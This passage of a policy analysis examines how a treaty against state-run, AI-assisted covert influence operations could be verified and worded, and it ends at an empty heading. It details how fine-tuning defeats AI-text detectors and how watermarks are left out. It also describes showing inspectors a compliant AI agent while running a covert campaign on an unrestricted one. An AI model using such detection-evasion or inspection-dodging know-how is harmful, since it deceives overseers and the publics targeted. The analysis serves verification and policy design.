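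Intelligence services may have better evidence than anyone else, but using it can expose the source. In January 2018 Dutch media reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera. Footage like this would impress a tribunal, but presenting it would reveal the surveillance to the hackers. Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusions and withhold the evidence.

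A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes how likely each word is to appear in a model's text, and software with the right key can later detect the pattern. Detection works best on long passages and becomes less reliable after translation or thorough rewriting. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, of what made and edited it. Many camera and software companies use the C2PA standard for these records, but taking a screenshot is enough to remove them. A missing watermark or record therefore doesn't prove how the file was made. Provenance records are more useful to victims of forgery, because a ministry that signs its genuine videos can show which ones it released, though an unsigned video could still be a real leak.

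China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their models' output. China and the EU could therefore both accept marking as a principle, though a covert operator would have no reason to comply.

### Detectors and false alarms

Detectors of AI text have become very accurate on long documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini wrongly flagged one (about 0.01 per cent).

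Those documents had an average length of 751 words, and many social media posts have fewer than 30. Results also depend on the detector's settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that one detector's false alarms rose about tenfold when “mixed” and lower-confidence results were also counted as AI. A treaty body would have to fix such settings in advance, because an accuser would prefer looser settings than the accused would.

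It would also have to choose between detectors that disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 articles. The two disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram found AI and GPTZero did not. A buyer would not expect this from detector companies' advertising. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists advertised accuracy figures as high as 99.98 per cent.

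Short posts are much harder to identify as AI-written, especially if the operator has trained the model privately. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) imitated a moderately skilled propagandist and generated 505,159 posts on subjects such as Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPTZero distinguished human posts from those written by an ordinary version of GPT-4o with 94.5 per cent accuracy. After the researchers trained the model further on 2,000 real tweets, accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent, no better than chance. This kind of training cost at most $26 per model. Even a detector trained on the altered model's own posts reached only 71.6 per cent. These models date from 2024 and newer detectors may do better, but the 97 per cent figure comes from much longer texts.

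Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the target accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and a foreign state runs 100 of them. A detector finds 95 per cent of the state's accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 95 state-run accounts and 9,999 others. A better detector might wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of the rest, or about 100 accounts.

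| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| State-run accounts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Other accounts flagged | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged account is state-run | 0.9% | 49% |

Even with the better detector, a tribunal that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about half the time, so a flag is a good reason to investigate an account but does not prove a breach.

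A very low error rate is also hard to confirm. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two detectors on 200 human texts and found no false alarms. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 false alarms in the example. Pangram produced no false alarms on 9,687 texts, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.03 per cent, or 300 false alarms.

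The example is also optimistic in assuming that the detector can identify state-run accounts, since a detector of AI text identifies only AI text. If 5 per cent of the platform's honest users write with AI's help, even a perfect detector would flag those users, about 50,000 people, many of whom post in a second language.

Combining different kinds of evidence can greatly reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged. Suppose investigators check whether the 195 accounts flagged by the better detector share devices, and this check catches 90 per cent of the state's accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That would leave about 86 state-run accounts and one innocent one. But this works only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. A text detector and a location check could both wrongly flag an exile who translates her posts with AI and connects through a VPN.

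Some models can also guess which company's AI wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 per cent of texts from eight other developers' models. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude. An investigator who trusted such guesses might ask Anthropic for logs it never had.

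The ability to identify authors from their writing style also threatens anonymous speakers. Without searching the web, Fable 5.2 correctly named the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. A government could use such a tool to unmask exiles under the pretext of treaty verification. Drafters should forbid any treaty body to identify private authors this way.

### Models that no outside company can monitor

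AI companies' logs cover only the use of their own services. DC Weekly, the fake American news site whose operators used an OpenAI model in 2023, had close technical ties to CopyCop, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. By 2025 Recorded Future had found signs that CopyCop was running its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, without the usual safeguards. Meta could not see the prompts given to such copies, whereas OpenAI might have been able to trace those that DC Weekly's operators sent to its model.

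Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

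The gap hardly matters for influence operations, because old models write well enough. The Llama 3 models that CopyCop apparently uses date from 2024, and the network set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so better safeguards in new models will not affect operators who are content with an old one.

A government can also use a model that it owns or that a domestic company runs under its authority. Logs may exist, but the accused state controls them. OpenAI could not explain why the Chinese operators it banned in June 2026 had used American AI, when the strategy OpenAI had described in February favoured locally installed Chinese models. Some operators will probably keep using foreign services, so company logs will remain useful. But a treaty that required such logs as proof would mostly catch careless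 operators.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers published several plans for verifying AI agreements in 2025 and 2026, but most concern how companies and governments develop powerful models. The methods in these plans would not reveal who was running a fake newspaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) deals with limits on the computing power used to train a model, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with limits on research. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely largely on tracking and inspecting specialised chips.

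*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the inputs and outputs of a group of AI chips. The paper describes the result as raw evidence of computer use, which others would still have to check against the rules. That check would be difficult for a ban on influence operations, because the same model on the same machine can produce both a translated press release and a fake voter's comment.

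*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) covers large-scale use of AI as well as training. It describes six layers of verification for operations that run thousands of advanced chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. An influence operation on a few rented servers would be too small for any of them.

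The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which would be well suited to detecting influence operations. Large campaigns need writers, managers and accountants, any of whom may talk. In 2015 the Russian journalist Lyudmila Savchuk took a job at the St Petersburg troll factory and then publicly described its work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Few people could safely report an operation while living at home, so parties to a treaty could offer them protection abroad.

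*Treaty-Following AI* proposes regulating use itself by having states deploy AI agents that generally obey instructions but refuse to do anything that violates a chosen treaty. Such an agent would decline to invent a Peruvian journalist, so other governments would have less need to monitor everything the ministry did with it. But the ministry could show inspectors this agent and run its covert campaign with an unrestricted one. The idea would therefore do more to prevent accidental breaches by officials than to stop a government that meant to cheat.

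### Who should examine the evidence

The Council of Europe experts list detection, attribution and international cooperation among the weak points in member states' response to foreign manipulation. A treaty with Russia and China would face the same problems, and the parties would trust each other much less. Drafters could choose one of four arrangements or combine them.

The simplest option is to let each government investigate and publish its own findings. In 2021 France set up VIGINUM, a service that detects foreign digital interference. It works from publicly accessible material and publishes its methods, so outsiders can check much of its reasoning. In May 2025 it released a technical report on Storm-1516, another name for CopyCop. Recorded Future lists VIGINUM among the organisations whose work broadly supports its own conclusions. Publishing this kind of evidence exposes no agents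 or intercepted calls, but it can show operators which traces to remove.

France's allies would probably trust VIGINUM, and some uninvolved governments might if their own experts could repeat its work. Russia would object that VIGINUM looks for operations against France but not for operations by France. In December 2020, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts aimed mainly at the Central African Republic and Mali, and linked it to people associated with the French military.

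A joint technical panel would include experts from rival states. A good precedent is the group of seismologists from East and West that began work in Geneva in 1976 on how to detect nuclear tests. They ran joint trials for years before states agreed on a comprehensive test ban. A panel on influence operations could likewise agree on methods before it had to examine a case. It could then answer limited questions, such as whether one operator controls sixty accounts, and leave others to decide whether the state is legally responsible.

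If Russian and American experts on a joint panel both signed a finding, uninvolved governments would have good reason to believe it. But governments might tell their experts what not to sign. Influence operations are also harder to study than explosions, because operators can read the panel's reports and change their methods. States would show the panel only what they were willing to show a rival, so their secret sources would be fairly safe but much of the best evidence would be missing.

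An independent body with access to company data could find out much more. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms to study certain risks. A treaty body could have similar rights to request data from platforms and AI companies in every member state. To protect users, it could send questions instead of collecting files. For example, it might give a company a list of accounts and ask whether they share devices or a source of payment. Even so, its findings could reveal how companies catch operators, and a careless or dishonest inspector could expose a dissident.

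The United States would not want Russian or Chinese staff to question American companies about their users. China would distrust a body that relied mainly on American data, and would have to decide whether Chinese companies would answer too. States may also turn against a body that accuses them or their allies. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed renewing the team's mandate in 2017. The following year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty organisation's own staff identify those responsible. An influence treaty should therefore give its body a permanent mandate from the start.

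A consultation procedure requires the least trust. The accuser puts questions to the accused, and other parties may attend. Each government decides which of its own evidence to reveal. The procedure can easily end without a result. In 1997 Cuba used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure to accuse the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The parties met and heard both sides but could not reach a firm conclusion.

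Consultations would be more useful with deadlines and a list of questions that the accused state must answer. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation of its procedures. If a state then ignored questions about 200 accounts, other governments could prove that breach from the correspondence alone, even if they never learned who ran the accounts. A state could meet the deadline with a false answer, but later evidence could contradict it.

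Drafters also have to decide how much proof each step requires. A government should be able to request consultations based on public evidence, including a detector's results. A finding that a state broke the treaty should require at least two kinds of evidence from different holders, and one kind should show the state's role. This evidence can be circumstantial. In the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim may rely more freely on inference when another state controls the territory where the evidence lies. The court still required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

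## Test three draft clauses against real cases

The three clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. Each is a complete rule based on one of the rival tests: falsehood, coercion, or deception about the source.

The falsehood clause:

*A State shall not spread, among the public of another State, information that it knows to be false and has produced with an artificial intelligence system, if that information destabilises the other State or is likely to do so. To destabilise a State means to cause serious public disorder, or a serious loss of public confidence in its institutions, its elections or its public services.*

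The coercion clause:

*A State shall not use an artificial intelligence system to coerce another State in its political process. To coerce means to threaten or inflict harm in order to obtain a political decision, or to deprive the other State of control over its elections, its legislation or the formation of its government. An attempt is also a breach.*

The hidden-role clause:

*A State shall not hide its role behind an invented or impersonated person in order to influence how people in another State vote in an election or referendum. This includes a State that orders or knowingly pays others to do so. If an automated system writes or posts most of the messages, this aggravates the breach, and the State shall answer any complaint within ten days instead of thirty.*

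### Eight cases

Doppelgänger, Dark Clark and the Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine are on record. The other five cases are simplified, and the results depend on these details:

- Labelled broadcaster: a state channel uses an AI newsreader to cover a foreign election. Its reports are one-sided but true, and every item names the state.
- News service: a government pays exiled journalists to write for readers in their censored home country. They use pen names for safety and translate with AI. The home page names the sponsor, but the articles do not.
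- True leak: before an election, AI-run accounts with invented owners spread genuine stolen emails.
- Tuned chatbot: a government secretly orders a company to make its chatbot favour the official line when foreigners ask about politics.
- Wartime message: an army clones an enemy general's voice and tells his troops to surrender.

The table assumes that an accuser has already proved the state's role, which nobody has done for Dark Clark. It also leaves out the separate exceptions for open speech and war. Each result depends on the words in quotation marks.

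| Case | Falsehood clause | Coercion clause | Hidden-role clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Unclear: “false”, “destabilises” | Not caught: “control” | Caught when it addressed elections: “vote” |
| Dark Clark | Unclear: “destabilises” | Not caught: “control” | Not caught in Peru, unclear elsewhere: “vote” |
| Pentagon vaccine campaign | Not caught: “artificial intelligence system” | Not caught: “artificial intelligence system” | Not caught: “vote” |
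| Labelled broadcaster | Not caught: “false” | Not caught: “control” | Not caught: “hide” |
| News service | Unclear: “false” | Not caught: “control” | Unclear: “hide” |
| True leak | Not caught: “false” | Unclear: “control” | Caught: “invented” |
| Tuned chatbot | Unclear: “knows” | Not caught: “control” | Not caught: “person” |
| Wartime message | Not caught: “public” | Not caught: “political” | Not caught: “vote” |

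### The words that decide the results

None of the clauses covers the Pentagon's campaign, although the Pentagon has admitted part of it. Two of them require an “artificial intelligence system”, but Reuters did not report any use of generative AI. The hidden-role clause specifies a “vote”, but the operators posing as Filipinos argued about masks and vaccines, not candidates. Deleting the AI requirement from the falsehood clause would not be enough to cover the campaign, because an accuser would still have to show that the operators knew their claims were false and that the posts were likely to cause a serious loss of confidence among people who already distrusted vaccines.

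The word “vote” also excludes most of Dark Clark. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, and Bot Mutiny reports that it was the first at that level the company had disrupted. Some of the activity appeared designed to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Antoniuk, but domestic politics includes much more than voting. The clause would therefore cover a fake persona with fifty followers who endorses a candidate, but not the operators who posed as a Peruvian education authority and got their story into the Polish press.

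The leaked emails are genuine, so the word “false” excludes them from the falsehood clause, however many fake accounts spread them. The hidden-role clause still applies because the accounts' owners are “invented”, which can be decided without reading the emails. “False” also fits Doppelgänger poorly. The Council of Europe experts describe its material as misleading and selectively framed, and a selective account of a real event may contain no false sentence.

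A good clause should allow the broadcaster's work, and probably the news service's too. The AI newsreader is an invented person, but the channel does not “hide” the state behind her. The news service is at greater risk. If it accurately reports that officials rigged an election, it will reduce public confidence in the country's institutions. Its only protection under the falsehood clause is that the report is true, and the government that rigged the election would deny that. Under the hidden-role clause, the same government could argue that a pen name is an invented person and that a sponsor named only on the home page is hidden.

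The coercion clause does not clearly cover any of the eight cases. It would apply if a state used AI to help break into a voter register, since that takes control of part of the election from the authorities. It would not apply to fake accounts, because they leave the authorities in control. The leak is unclear only because some governments, such as Norway's, would treat leaking hacked material as intervention if it altered the result.

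### Wording that others have proposed

China's negotiators wanted the UN cybercrime convention to include a much broader rule that would make spreading false information a crime, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. As reported, the proposed offence requires no state sponsor, foreign audience or harm, so it could cover a citizen who repeats a rumour at home. The Record expected Western states to oppose it as a threat to human rights.

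The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, has proposed something far narrower. In its *FOC Joint Statement on Information Integrity Online and Elections* (2024), it asks states not to conduct or sponsor campaigns that wilfully spread inaccurate information "with the intent and effect" of undermining justice or democratic processes. Because of the "and", a state that tried to undermine an election and failed would not have broken the commitment. The falsehood clause is stricter because likely harm is enough to breach it. But the Coalition's statement also covers campaigns against a state's own citizens, which the three illustrative clauses do not.

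*Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* (Dias, 2023) contains the closest match for coercion, a set of voluntary norms drafted for a policy dialogue between the EU and Canada. Under one of them, states should not interfere in others' affairs through activities that “aim to coerce, employ coercive means, or cause coercive effects”. This norm is broader than the coercion clause because any one of the three would be enough, but it uses the word “coerce” to explain “coercive”, so it would not settle whether Doppelgänger coerced anyone.

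Another of Dias's norms would fit the vaccine campaign better than any of the three clauses. It covers manipulation that undermines another state's “inherently governmental functions”, and its examples include disinformation or propaganda that affects “public crisis management policies”. The Philippines' Covid response was clearly such a policy, but an accuser would still have to show that the posts undermined it.

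ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, signed by international lawyers, also mentions false pandemic claims about vaccines and masks in its preamble. It tells states not to violate people's rights to life and health through information operations, but this protects only individuals “within their jurisdiction”. The Pentagon could reply that Filipinos in Manila were not within American jurisdiction. The Statement separately requires governments to protect their own people from foreign operations, but that duty would fall on the Philippines.

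The Statement defines an information operation as any use of digital resources “to change or reinforce attitudes or behaviours of the targeted audience”. Katz (2021), in *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law*, calls this definition very broad. All eight cases would fit it, including the labelled broadcaster. The breadth matters little in the Statement, which prohibits only operations that violate other rules, but a treaty that banned everything within the definition would outlaw an embassy's website.

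The same group of lawyers issued an earlier statement on elections. *Interference* (2020), a law blog's summary of it, says that states must refrain from cyber operations with adverse consequences for another state's electoral processes, including the provision of substantive information to voters. That rule could cover the leak without proof of false accounts, but the parties would have to agree that the consequences were adverse, and voters who learned something true about a candidate might not think they were.

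Chimène Keitner, a law professor who has advised the US State Department, came closest to the hidden-role clause. In CNAS's *Protecting Election Integrity by Prohibiting Deception and Disenfranchisement* (2020), she proposed an “anti-deception norm” that would, for example, stop Russia from creating fake American personas on social media to influence a US election. She also wanted to prohibit false information about where and how to vote, which the hidden-role clause leaves to a separate rule. Like the word “vote”, her example is limited to elections, so it would not cover the trick on the Peruvian schools or the vaccine campaign.

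*From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020), from a Dutch think tank, suggests a norm against covert election interference that would prohibit more kinds of concealment. It would allow RT, the BBC and publicly declared funding of civil society, but prohibit hacking, clandestine funding of civil society and “non-transparent strategic communication”. That last phrase would cover a ministry that secretly pays a real professor to write about a foreign election, which the hidden-role clause allows. The norm would also give Western governments less freedom to support opposition groups in secret.

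In *Banning Covert Foreign Election Interference*, Knake asks the United States to restrain its own intelligence agencies first, and warns against leaving the key term undefined. An American executive order prohibits assassination without defining it, so government lawyers concluded that the ban protected only foreign leaders and officials, and that different standards applied in war. Knake writes that, under this interpretation, the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 did not count as an assassination. Government lawyers could interpret “hide”, “invented” and “influence” just as narrowly.

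A very broad ban is no safer. The charter of the Organization of American States prohibits intervention in any form, yet Knake counts seventeen elections in which the United States has covertly interfered since the charter took effect. Knake's own wording has a different problem for a global treaty. It protects “democratic elections”, so a state accused of interfering could reply that the election was not democratic.

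OpenAI's working definition of covert influence operations covers attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes “without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them”. The words “or intentions” help investigators, but in a treaty they would let a government accuse any labelled broadcaster of concealing its real aims.

The Kofi Annan Foundation, which works on elections, instead offers a checklist of six characteristics of malicious interference, beginning with manipulative online practices. It treats the presence of these characteristics as confirming malicious intent. An accuser could then infer intent from conduct and would not have to find secret orders. But the list includes disinformation, so a tribunal would again have to rule on what is true.

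### What an accuser could prove

| Clause | Element | Could an accuser prove it? | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | The state's role | Sometimes, and often late | Contracts, invoices, leaked orders, intelligence |
| Falsehood | “false” | Often for a forged document or a wrong date, seldom for a political claim | Public records, the supposed author |
| Falsehood | “knows” | Seldom | Instructions to an AI model, internal reports, posts repeated after a correction |
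| Falsehood, coercion | Use of AI | Only if operators used a company's model or made a mistake | Company logs, a model's notes left in the text |
| Falsehood | “destabilises” | Hardly ever; likely harm is a matter of judgement | Surveys, records of disorder, expert opinion |
| Coercion | “threaten or inflict harm” | Usually | The threat itself, damaged systems |
| Coercion | “control” | Yes for a technical attack, hardly for persuasion | Election authorities' records |
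| Hidden role | “invented or impersonated” | Usually | Platform records, a denial from the real person or newspaper |
| Hidden role | “hide” | Usually | The messages themselves |
| Hidden role | “to influence how people […] vote” | Often | Content and timing of posts, instructions to a model |
| Hidden role | “automated system”, “most of the messages” | Seldom | Posting patterns, company logs |

The effects requirement is the weakest part of the falsehood clause. Dias explains that manipulated information seldom causes wider harm directly, because people first have to act on it. Under many rules of international law, the test is therefore whether harm was foreseeable, not whether the conduct caused it. The words "or is likely to do so" follow that approach. An accuser would not have to prove that a forged video caused a riot, but governments could still disagree about whether a riot was likely.

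Even audience size can be misleading. In one operation that OpenAI investigated, the only X account with a substantial following had 17,000 followers. It began in 2014 under another name and had been silent for years, so OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken it over along with its followers. The company said it had too little evidence to judge the effect of the operation's hidden work, such as attempts to manipulate individuals.

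Much of the evidence needed under the hidden-role clause is easier to obtain. *Le Monde* can confirm that it did not publish a page, and an education authority can confirm that it did not send an email. Company logs can also show the purpose, but they don't always identify the client. Bot Mutiny notes that the Dark Clark operators sent reports to a superior whose identity is unknown.

An accuser could not prove the aggravating factor in Dark Clark, because the operators mainly used ChatGPT for internal reports and nobody has shown that a machine wrote "most" of the messages. Aggravating factors work better in national law. The Council of Europe experts list six countries, including France, Germany and Britain, where courts can increase a penalty if someone committed the offence for a foreign actor. A court can establish that from one contract, without determining whether a person or a machine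 wrote each message.

### A revised clause

The hidden-role clause is the strongest of the three because it covers two of the covert cases at least in part, clearly leaves the labelled broadcaster alone and requires no proof of effects. The revision below responds to its failures, with the new words in bold:

*A State shall not hide its role behind an invented or impersonated person **or organisation, including one that an AI system operates,** in order to influence **public debate, voting or the use of public services** in another State. This includes a State that orders or knowingly pays others to do so. **A State does not hide its role if each message plainly names it.** If **the State uses more than a hundred such identities, it** shall answer any complaint within ten days instead of thirty.*

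The word “organisation” makes it clear that the clause covers cloned newspapers and the fake education authority. The longer list of purposes covers the Peruvian schools and the vaccine campaign. The sentence about naming the state protects the news service if it labels every article, and its journalists can keep their pen names. Automation no longer makes a breach more serious. AI personas are now only an example of a false identity, and the shorter deadline depends on the number of identities, which platforms can count.

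With these changes, the clause covers Doppelgänger, Dark Clark, the vaccine campaign and the leak, provided an accuser can prove the state's role. It does not cover the labelled broadcaster, the labelled news service or the wartime message. It also does not cover the tuned chatbot, because the chatbot operates under its own name. Covering it would require the separate clause on secretly directed AI systems.

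A minimum number of accounts would have kept out petty complaints, but it would also have excluded the deception in Peru, for which the operators claimed to have used a single fake email address. The revised clause therefore has no minimum, and governments would have to accept some petty complaints, such as one about a single embassy intern's poor judgment.

The greatest loss is that the clause is no longer limited to voting, because "public debate" covers much of what intelligence services do abroad. The United States would also have to stop using invented foundations to hide its funding for foreign media, even where an American label on every article would endanger an outlet's staff and readers.

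Washington may overestimate what it would lose in elections. Knake cites research by the political scientist Dov Levin on 81 American interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. Open interventions raised the favoured side's vote share by an average of 5.4 per cent, and covert ones by 2.2 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because governments may choose secrecy when open support would backfire.

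Under the revision, using AI also no longer counts as making deception worse. A state that ran ninety AI personas would get the longer deadline, while one that employed two hundred clerks, each using one fake name, would get the shorter one. Governments that joined the negotiations out of concern about AI might find that hard to explain at home.

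## Choose the legal form and the forum

The revised clause against false identities could appear in a treaty open to every state, a convention among one region's governments, an understanding between two rivals or a voluntary norm. Even if the wording were identical, the form would affect how an injured state could respond to a breach. It may respond to a treaty breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending an air traffic agreement. If the clause is only a voluntary norm, the state is limited to acts that are lawful anyway, such as refusing visas or expelling diplomats.

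States have not negotiated the clause in any of these forms, so the entries below are estimates.

| Form | Who would probably join | How precise the text could be | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty agreed by consensus | Possibly every major power | Vague wherever a major power objects | Legal responsibility, and whatever procedure every party accepted |
| Global treaty adopted by vote | Many states, perhaps without the United States, Russia or China | Fairly precise | Legal responsibility, but only for parties |
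| Regional convention | Most European states and some partners | Precise, or principles only | Legal responsibility for parties; sanctions on outsiders |
| Two-party understanding | Two rivals | Precise if it is narrow | A private complaint, then the end of the deal |
| Voluntary norm | Nearly everyone | Usually vague | Criticism and other lawful responses |

### The Council of Europe

European governments have made the most progress, working through the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. In November 2025 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the members' governments, set up a committee of experts on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Twelve states, including France, Britain, Poland and Moldova, had seats. The experts met four times in less than seven weeks.

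The Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, said on 20 March 2026 that the organisation was already “working on a new legal instrument”, according to its *Building resilience to disinformation and foreign information manipulation and interference*. No government body had yet approved the organisation's study. Its committee on crime problems did so a week later, and the Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2026) for that meeting records that some delegations drew attention to the time pressure.

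The study appeared on 10 April. On 15 May, in Chişinău, ministers asked Berset for proposals on negotiating “an appropriate legal instrument, including a possible framework convention”. In their decision, the Council of Europe's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2026), they set no deadline and asked him to report back “in due course”.

The experts left several questions open and could not agree on what counts as interference. Some member states use the word only for information activities, while others also apply it to a wider hybrid strategy that may combine propaganda with sabotage or cyberattacks. A treaty based on the wider definition could end up dealing mainly with arson and hacking, which are already crimes.

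The Council of Europe experts also disagreed about criminal law. Opponents of new offences feared that these might restrict freedom of expression and duplicate existing treaties. Supporters thought states could exchange evidence and extradite suspects more easily if they recognised some offences, such as illegal campaign finance, as related to foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The experts recommended leaving the decision to whichever committee drafts the instrument.

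They also disagreed about the form of the instrument. A recommendation takes effect at once and commits every member politically, but it isn't binding and cannot include non-members. A convention binds the states that ratify it, can set up a committee to monitor them and can admit countries from outside Europe. A framework convention is also binding, but it consists mostly of principles and leaves each party more choice in applying them. The organisation's secretariat prefers a framework convention, partly because it could leave any criminal offences optional.

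Governments were still divided over the legal form in June, according to the Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2026) from that month's meeting on crime problems. Moldova supported a framework convention and Austria a binding text. Germany wanted a recommendation and no new crimes. France thought a recommendation would be right if the instrument dealt with criminal law. Alain Berset has since told the organisation's parliamentary assembly about “work towards a Framework Convention”, which is firmer than what the ministers decided. In August, Kanstinger (2026) reported in *Committee of Ministers Give Green Light to CoE Action on Information Manipulation* that the form and scope both remained open. No public decision seems to have followed by early December.

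The greater difficulty for anyone who wants a ban on covert campaigns is that the experts did not suggest one. Their list of possible contents covers a shared understanding of the threat, media literacy, online platforms, election security, cooperation between national authorities, guidance on attribution and, as a last resort, criminal law. A party could carry out all of this and still run fake accounts in Africa. The guidance on attribution would help prove a breach, since it might include standards of evidence and safeguards against politically motivated accusations.

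In the Council of Europe's *The New Democratic Pact for Europe* (2026), Berset describes the instrument as "designed to protect democratic choice without policing speech". A rule that binds only states would fit that aim well.

A framework convention could also leave the definition out. The Council of Europe's 1995 framework convention on national minorities does not define a national minority, because governments could not agree on who qualified. The Council's 2024 framework convention on AI does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. A similar exclusion in a FIMI convention would have the same drawback as the one in the EU's AI Act.

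Drafters could put the definition in a later protocol, as governments did with limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained general duties, and the Montreal Protocol added the limits two years later. But nothing would oblige the parties to a FIMI convention to adopt the protocol.

### The UN's new cyber forum

Russia and China are more likely to discuss a rule at the UN, where the Global Mechanism has replaced the Open-Ended Working Group. Its full name combines titles proposed by France and Russia, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The mechanism has an annual plenary, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years. States scheduled its organising meeting for March 2026.

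One thematic group deals with security problems in general, and the other with helping poorer countries build their capacity. Information campaigns are not the named subject of either group. Governments can still raise such campaigns as a threat, but neither group's task is to write a rule.

Like the earlier UN groups, the mechanism works by consensus. Many countries wanted a third group, on international law, but others feared that it could become a place to draft a new cyber treaty. Their opposition was enough to block it. Negotiators also cut a reference to a Red Cross resolution from the 2025 report to balance the removal of a reference to the proposed treaty. They could drop a clause on influence operations in a similar trade over an unrelated issue.

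The mechanism also has no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores a norm. Paul Meyer calls this an “accountability deficit” in *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN*. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that Meyer advises, has proposed peer review modelled on the UN Human Rights Council's, which examines each country's record in turn. A state under review would have to answer questions about its own campaigns in front of other governments. It could deny running them, but regular reviews would at least produce a public record of its answers.

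### What consensus did to the talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them for more than a decade, also working by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Governments could therefore work on the content without first deciding whether the instrument would bind them.

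The search for agreement affected the wording. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that some participants complained during the drafting that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had dropped out even though delegates had already agreed on it. Engineers can test at least some of those qualities. The talks also used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves each army considerable freedom to decide what its context requires.

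By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a United Nations meeting.

Governments met in Geneva in November to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On the last day, Russia refused to accept the word “negotiate” in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed instead to “elaborate, by consensus, an instrument” and left the instrument's legal status unsettled. The parties will keep talking until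 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Countries other than Russia have also been obstacles. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States and Japan were among the countries that blocked progress towards binding rules in 2021.

The Geneva talks suggest that rival states can agree on much of a text while its legal status is undecided, and that serious resistance comes when the text might bind them. At the UN, drafters might therefore get agreed elements of a definition but no treaty. These elements would still be useful because a smaller group of states could adopt them elsewhere. But the drafters would have to guard against losing testable words, since “false identity” could easily become “inappropriate identity” in the last week of a negotiation.

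Supporters of a treaty can also move it from a forum that requires consensus to one that decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not joined, and the United States signed without ratifying. A vote could likewise prevent a few states from blocking a precise definition of influence operations, though the treaty might begin without the governments whose campaigns cause most concern.

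### Narrower promises

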